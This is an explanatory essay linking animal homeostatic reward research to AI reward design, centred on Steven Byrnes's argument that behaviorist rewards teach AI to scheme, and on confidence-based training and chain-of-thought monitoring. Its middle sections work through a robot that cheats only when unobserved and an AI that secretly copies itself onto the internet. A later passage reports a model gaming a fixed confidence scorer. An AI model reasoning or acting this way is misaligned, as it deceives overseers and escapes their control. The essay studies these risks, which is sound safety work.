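Dopamine neurons respond to salt in opposite ways depending on the body's need for it. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), their activity falls below baseline when normal rats taste a salty solution, but in salt-depleted rats it rises higher than it does for sugar.

Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, tested whether such effects are specific to one need. They trained mice to go to a food port after one tone and a water port after another. Hungry mice completed 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials, and thirsty mice did the reverse. Dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the tone that matched the mouse's need.

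Mamaligas and colleagues activated hunger-promoting neurons in the hypothalamus of mice that had eaten and drunk freely. The average dopamine response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.1 in standardised units, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly. The dopamine response therefore depends on the brain's hunger signal, which an experimenter can manipulate without changing the body's need for food.

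These recordings also bear on the theory of Millidge and colleagues, which predicts that dopamine neurons differ in how strongly they respond to different types of reward. Their evidence came from 19 neurons in one monkey. In the mice, 72% of the recorded neurons responded to both tones during hunger and 62% during thirst. This counts against the version of the theory in which each neuron handles one type of reward, but they also describe a version in which each neuron handles a mixture of types.

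Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, infused salt solutions into the mouths of salt-depleted rats. In rats that became satiated, dopamine responses and then appetitive behaviour dropped sharply, but only after the rats had received enough sodium to replace their typical loss. This supports a set point but fits less well with a drive equal to the squared deviation from it. Under that drive, successive one-unit doses for a rat that is 6 units short would be worth 11, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1, a gradual decline. If the drive were the absolute deviation, each of the first six doses would be worth 1 and the seventh −1, which looks more like a sharp drop. But that drive wouldn't make a hungry animal avoid risk as long as it stays below its set point. The reward may instead decline gradually, with the brain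 responding to it only above a threshold.

Some reward-related signals do not fall when an animal is full. *Ventral Pallidum Cholinergic Neurons Respond to Reward and Signal Reward Value* (2026) reports that a group of neurons in mice responded more strongly to a milk reward when the mice were full, while the neurons' responses to cues stayed the same. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the activity of any one group of neurons as a direct measurement of the animal's reward.

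### The body and the inferred reward function

Like the bird's hunger, a rat's sodium level lies outside the part of the animal that learns and decides. These experiments therefore mainly support rewards that depend on a part of the environment state that the animal senses internally. They are not evidence of rewards for memory records such as the bird's visit counters. A reward that depends on the estimate K̂ is closer to a reward on beliefs, because in Duriez and colleagues' model the animal learns from experience what a taste will do to its body. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) warn in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define.

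Researchers also have to infer an animal's reward function from its behaviour and brain activity, and several functions can fit equally well. For example, Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus T for tasty food. They show that, with a squared drive, this has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the energy the meal provides. If K is 6 units and T is 12, the animal behaves as if its set point were 1 unit higher. It would behave the same way if it underestimated its energy by 1 unit. Varying the size of the meal could reveal the bonus, because the shift would be 2 units for a meal of 3 units. But this test could not distinguish a higher set point from a constant underestimate, since drive depends only on the difference between the set point and the animal's estimate of its energy.

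The theory applies only to rewards that help regulate a bodily variable. Social rewards and novelty have no corresponding regulatory system, and Keramati and Gutkin call extending the theory to them a key challenge.

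## Rewards computed from what a trained model is thinking

Drive theory explains why food is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one, but not why people care about a friend's troubles. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the human brain also computes rewards from thoughts, and that designers of advanced AI may need to do something similar. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on something inside the agent, such as what it believes or plans.

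Almost all rewards in the research literature are behaviorist. The score in a video game depends on what happens in the game. When developers train a chatbot on human preferences, a separate reward model scores the chatbot's text without access to the computation that produced the text. The textbook exception is curiosity, which rewards an agent for encountering things that are new to it or that its own model predicts badly.

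The penalty for model error in Sorg and colleagues' simulations is also non-behaviorist, because it depends on the probability that the bird's model assigned to an event. Their recency bonus is less clear, because the visit counters are in the bird's memory but anyone watching the bird could keep the same counters. A reward computed from internal state can therefore be behaviorist in substance if the memory only records visible events.

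### Violations that nobody notices

Byrnes argues that behaviorist rewards will eventually lead to AI that schemes, meaning it pretends to cooperate while looking for opportunities to escape control or do serious harm. By this definition, an AI can be a schemer even if no opportunity ever comes.

Suppose a household robot loses 5 points whenever its owner notices that it has broken a rule. Let b be 1 when the robot breaks a rule and c be 1 when the owner notices. The robot learns to predict the penalty as w_b·b + w_c·c. If the owner notices every violation, b and c are always equal, and any two weights that add up to −5 fit the data. The robot may have learned that breaking rules is bad or that being discovered is bad. A single unnoticed violation settles which, because it has b = 1, c = 0 and no penalty, so w_b must be 0 and w_c must be −5.

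An unnoticed violation can also pay better than obeying the rule. Suppose the robot gets 1 point if the kitchen looks clean on camera. Cleaning costs it 0.3 points in effort, while holding up a photograph of a clean kitchen costs nothing but is against the rules. Cleaning is then worth 0.7. If the owner notices the photograph with probability p and the robot loses its point as well as the 5, the photograph is worth

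(1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p.

If p is 10% on average, the photograph is worth 0.4, and a robot that treats all occasions alike will clean. A more capable robot may learn that p is only 1% when the house is empty. The photograph is then worth 0.94, so this robot cleans when someone is at home and cheats when it is alone. Raising the penalty to 50 would lower the photograph's value in the empty house to 0.49, but no penalty helps when p is zero.

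Byrnes expects such a learner to start with small, deniable violations and come to regard unnoticed rule-breaking as good in general. His main example of where this could lead is an AI that wants to secretly copy itself onto the internet. The copy could gather money and computing power, which would help with almost any goal, from winning video games to writing a scientific paper. The argument doesn't require the AI to want reward for its own sake, so it is consistent with the point that training on a reward may produce an agent with some other goal.

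Designers could try to prevent this by setting traps, in which the AI seems to have a chance to misbehave unseen but is being watched. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts that they would change what the AI wants. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes will still leave if the guards are gone and the gate is open, because his failures taught him which escapes don't work without making him like prison. Similarly, a trap raises the robot's estimate of p on certain occasions but doesn't change the value of an unnoticed photograph.

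AI assistants could help the owner notice more violations. One critic pointed out that they only need to be good enough that the learner can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Byrnes accepts that this might keep an AI from getting out of control. But his claim is about what the AI would want to do if it were certain nobody would notice, and a few missed violations may be enough to teach it to want to commit violations in that situation.

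Another objection is that learning may favour simple motives, and "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that game-playing programs can already learn exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in *Pac-Man* except when they turn blue. Simplicity can decide between the two motives only while the rewards fit both, and after the first profitable violation that goes unnoticed, the rewards fit only the second. This reply assumes that such violations occur during training. Byrnes thinks perfect detection is impossible, which is plausible for broad, open-ended tasks, but how often a learner would find chances to profit from unnoticed violations is an empirical question.

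### The kind of learner Byrnes assumes

The argument is mainly about what Byrnes calls brain-like AGI, a future AI that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects using methods similar to the human brain's. He expects it to be a form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. Such an agent learns a model that predicts a plan's results and a value function, the critic, that estimates how good the plan is. After the agent carries out a plan, the reward it receives updates the value function.

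An agent like this can choose a plan it has never tried, because the critic assigns a high value to the plan's predicted consequences. If the plan is to copy itself onto the internet, a bad reward afterwards comes too late to prevent it. The critic's valuation can also differ from the reward function. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medication that makes the drug less rewarding, which changes their own reward function to match their values.

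One reader objected that training rewards cover only a limited period, so harmful plans should become attractive only if they bring rewards within that period. Byrnes answered that his ten-year-old has a career plan for the next 30 years. An agent that judges plans by their imagined consequences can plan further ahead than the periods over which it received rewards.

Byrnes's argument applies less strongly to language models, which first learn to predict large amounts of text. In 2025 he thought most of their competence still came from this stage. He believes the argument will apply equally to future language models if the overwhelming share of their competence comes from reinforcement learning. He also notes that models trained on tasks with checkable answers have lied and cheated, but he doesn't count obvious lies as examples of the scheming he predicts, because developers can find them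 and train them away.

### Caring about what nobody sees

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that the brain's reward function takes thoughts as input. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. The aliens are so far away that their fate could never affect him, and nobody would know what he chose. He would still refuse, because thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself. He concludes that drives related to compassion, morality and self-image work in this way.

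A simpler example shows what the brain would need for this. Suppose the reward function can recognise a big spider in view and gives a reward of −1, but can't recognise a spider that someone only believes is nearby. Because the two situations are similar, the learned value of "unseen spider nearby" may also start at −1. If no negative reward follows, and each occasion moves the value 10% of the way to zero, it reaches about −0.12 after 20 occasions. The person then feels better as soon as they close their eyes. If instead a predictor trained on visible spiders responds to thoughts of unseen ones and produces a reward of −1 each time, the learned value stays at −1. Byrnes calls this generalisation upstream of the reward signal.

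He suggests that compassion works similarly. The brain has inborn detectors for faces, voices and other signs that a person is present, and uses them to train a second detector that responds to thoughts about people. Let C(x) be the second detector's estimate, given the thought x, of how much someone is suffering, and let y be the suffering that the senses reveal. Let g be 1 when a person is present and 0 otherwise. A minimal version of the update rule is

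C(x) ← C(x) + α·g·(y − C(x)),

while the reward always includes the term −w·C(x), whether anyone is present or not. The weight w sets the strength of compassion, and α is a step size. When g is 0, the detector keeps running but does not learn. Experience with absent people therefore can't teach it that their suffering doesn't matter.

Byrnes describes this as a way of deliberately fitting an agent's desires less closely to its reward. If desires follow the reward too exactly, the agent exploits the reward function's errors. For example, an agent rewarded for human approval might force people to approve. But if learning stops too soon, the agent may end up with desires that depend on accidents of its early experience. Byrnes thinks stopping all updates to desires at a fixed time is too crude, and suggests stopping certain updates in certain situations, as the compassion detector does.

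Pride is another reward that comes from a thought. According to Byrnes, people get a little of the reward of approval just by imagining how their friends would react to seeing them now. This can make good conduct rewarding in itself, rather than as a means to later praise. The same drive also produces ordinary plans to impress people, which may involve deception.

Byrnes sketches a paperclip maker that values more than outcomes. It scores each plan by how well the plan fits the idea that there will be many paperclips and the idea that humans will remain in control. If one plan scores 0.9 and 0.1 on these ideas and another scores 0.6 and 0.9, the second plan wins by 0.75 to 0.5 with equal weights, but the first wins by 0.82 to 0.63 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Whether humans remain in control depends on the whole course of events and not just how it ends, since an AI could take control from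 humans now and return it much later.

None of these design ideas is ready to implement. Byrnes calls them frames for thinking about the problem and says he doesn't yet know how to combine them. A reward function has to be a working program, and a program that rewards compassion would have to match the idea of compassion to parts of a learned model, as with Hibbard's utility functions. Byrnes points out that if the match is slightly wrong, an AI might feel compassion for other AIs and be indifferent to humans.

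He treats human social instincts as proof that suitable reward functions exist. This argument depends on his account of how those instincts work. The experiments with salt-depleted rats show that a cue's value can depend on the body's state, but they don't test whether a belief about someone else's suffering produces a reward.

### Gaming a reward on thoughts

A thought detector will also make mistakes. Let b now be 1 when the agent has a harmful thought, and c be 1 when the detector flags one. If the detector misses some harmful thoughts, the agent can learn that only flagged thoughts are bad, just as the robot learned that only discovery is bad. When a reader raised this objection, Byrnes partly agreed, saying that his pessimistic argument applies to at least some non-behaviorist rewards. One example is curiosity, which he thinks makes an AI harder to align.

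Byrnes (2026) replies more fully in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He argues that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and that prediction errors update beliefs while rewards update desires. On this account, a reward computed from a person's beliefs doesn't directly change those beliefs. Language models don't have this separation, and Byrnes thinks that training them in the straightforward way on a reward computed from their internal states is almost certainly a very bad idea.

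He later added a footnote that weakens this reply. If the agent happens to form a rewarding but harmful plan that the detector misses, it will become more likely to repeat that plan. Separating beliefs from desires therefore removes one way for the detector to fail, but the agent can still be rewarded for harmful plans the detector misses. Similarly, a person who avoids news of a famine may know that people are starving and still feel little distress. Byrnes says that human social instincts are less reliable in practice than they seem in theory, and that his approach may not be viable.

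*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on such methods. It suggests that opponents expect leading laboratories to adopt the results, which would break the tools auditors use to check for scheming. In the paper's view, adoption is less likely than opponents think, because the laboratories would have to make difficult changes to highly optimised training systems. That is a reason to expect a delay, but the laboratories might still make the changes if the methods made models much more capable.

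### Rewarding a language model for its confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained language models using a simple internal quantity, the models' own confidence, as the reward. Their method, Intuitor, is described in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* and doesn't use correct answers or human ratings.

A language model writes text in small units called tokens. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The reward, called self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from being equal. For an answer of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

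self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V·pᵢ(j)),

where pᵢ(j) is the probability that the model gives to token j at step i. If all tokens are equally likely at every step, each V·pᵢ(j) is 1 and the reward is 0.

With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. But probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.27. A model that splits most of its probability evenly between two tokens can therefore score higher than one that clearly favours a single token, if it gives the remaining tokens very little probability. The formula also doesn't measure whether the answer is true.

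For each problem, the model writes several answers. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares their rewards within the group:

advantage = (self-certainty of the answer − group average) / group standard deviation.

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If three answers have self-certainties of 10, 11 and 12, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Self-certainties of 10, 10.1 and 10.2 would give the same advantages, so only relative confidence within the group matters. A small penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

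This could work because models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems, and confident answers are more often correct. Zhao and colleagues trained the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each update used seven answers to each of 128 problems. They compared Intuitor with two versions of the same algorithm, one that rewards correct answers and one that rewards agreement with the most common answer in the group. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 3-billion-parameter model solved. The first two tests are in mathematics and the last two in programming.

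| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, Intuitor produced most of the gain that training on correct answers did, scoring 3.4 points lower on GSM8K and 2.4 lower on MATH500. It did better than training on correct answers on the programming tests, even though all the training problems were mathematical. Zhao and colleagues observed that models trained with Intuitor often reasoned in ordinary language before writing code, and they suggest that this helped.

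Part of the improvement seems to come from better use of abilities the model already had. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 0.2% of the GSM8K problems because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. After training on self-certainty, it solved 71.1%. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test that Zhao and colleagues ran without those prompts, its score rose only from 29.7% to 31.0%. The larger model's score rose from 37.7% to 37.9% with Intuitor and to 40.3% with training on correct answers. The tests also differ in subject, so the prompts may not fully explain the difference, but these results don't suggest that the models gained much new knowledge from training on self-certainty.

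### When the gains stop

The larger model trained with Intuitor improved at mathematics early. After ten updates, it solved 81.1% of GSM8K and 61.8% of MATH500, slightly more than in the main results, although the difference on MATH500 is only three problems out of 500. Training on correct answers was slower at first, reaching 75.8% and 59.6% after ten updates, but later overtook Intuitor. Confidence may therefore be most useful for quickly bringing out abilities a model already has.

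Training can also fail outright. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model to compute the self-certainty of each answer. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to raise its score by adding a different, already solved problem to the end of its answers. The answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the model in training scored its own answers, so that the scorer changed along with it.

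Zhao and colleagues also report that training collapsed when they adjusted the model directly to increase its self-certainty, instead of using self-certainty to decide which answers to strengthen. Training also collapsed with random rewards and with a related reward for low entropy. Intuitor worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters and on models from two other families, Llama and OLMo. Self-certainty separated correct from incorrect answers better in models trained with Intuitor than in models trained on correct answers, even though the Intuitor models had become more confident overall.

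*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether rewarding average self-certainty leads to sustained improvement. An answer that is moderately certain throughout can have the same average as one that combines near-certain filler with a guess at the decisive step. The paper proposes sorting the tokens by certainty and comparing answers at several levels of this ranking. The comparisons produce votes that give each answer one of two possible rewards, and training uses this feedback selectively. The paper reports better performance than existing methods based on internal feedback.

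### Keeping a model's reasoning out of its reward

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It contains far more information about a model's plans than a confidence score does, and developers read it to look for misconduct. Optimising a model against a monitor of its reasoning can make the monitor less informative.

OpenAI therefore tries to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. Its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they also advise against giving automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, access to the model's step-by-step reasoning.

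OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that, contrary to the company's own policy, graders accidentally scored chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how easily monitors can detect misconduct, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with this analysis. The incident suggests that limited, accidental grading need not cause obvious damage, but it provides little evidence about deliberate and sustained grading.

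Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, and that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The researchers call both imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment.

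OpenAI's policy makes the reward more behaviorist in Byrnes's sense. It keeps the reasoning available as evidence of misconduct while leaving the graders with less information about why a model acted as it did. Byrnes's objection to behaviorist rewards still applies to whatever the graders miss. But he agrees that rewarding today's language models for how their thoughts look would be a mistake, so his disagreement with the policy is about future agents of a different design.

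### How far confidence can test the proposal

A fixed copy of the original model computes its score from the finished text alone, so the reward is behaviorist. When the model in training scores itself, the reward depends on its current predictions, so it is non-behaviorist. Of the two, the model learned to exploit the behaviorist reward, which seems at first to support Byrnes.

However, the two versions also differ in whether the scorer changes during training, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the stability to this difference. Byrnes's compassion detector stays fixed whenever nobody is present, so it resembles the scorer that failed in this respect. But it reads the agent's beliefs instead of its text, and in Byrnes's design rewards don't directly change those beliefs. In Intuitor, the same network produces the answers and the confidence, so every update can change both. The experiments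 therefore can't show whether Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires would protect a detector.

Confidence also carries much less information than the content of a thought. A model can be equally confident when planning to help someone and when planning to rob them, and self-certainty would give both plans the same reward. Success with this signal shows that an internal quantity can train useful behaviour, but not that rewarding thoughts would make an agent care about anyone. The failures show that a model can raise an internal score without getting better at its task, so more elaborate scores also call for caution.

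A closer test would give an agent opportunities to break a rule unseen. In one experiment that a reader suggested to Byrnes, an agent learns to use information but sometimes comes across information it isn't supposed to use. For example, a programming agent might occasionally see the tests for its code. Researchers could train one agent with a reward on outcomes and others with different rewards on their internal states, then measure how quickly each starts to cheat. They would also need to vary how often the detector makes mistakes, because Byrnes and his critics disagree about what happens when it is imperfect.
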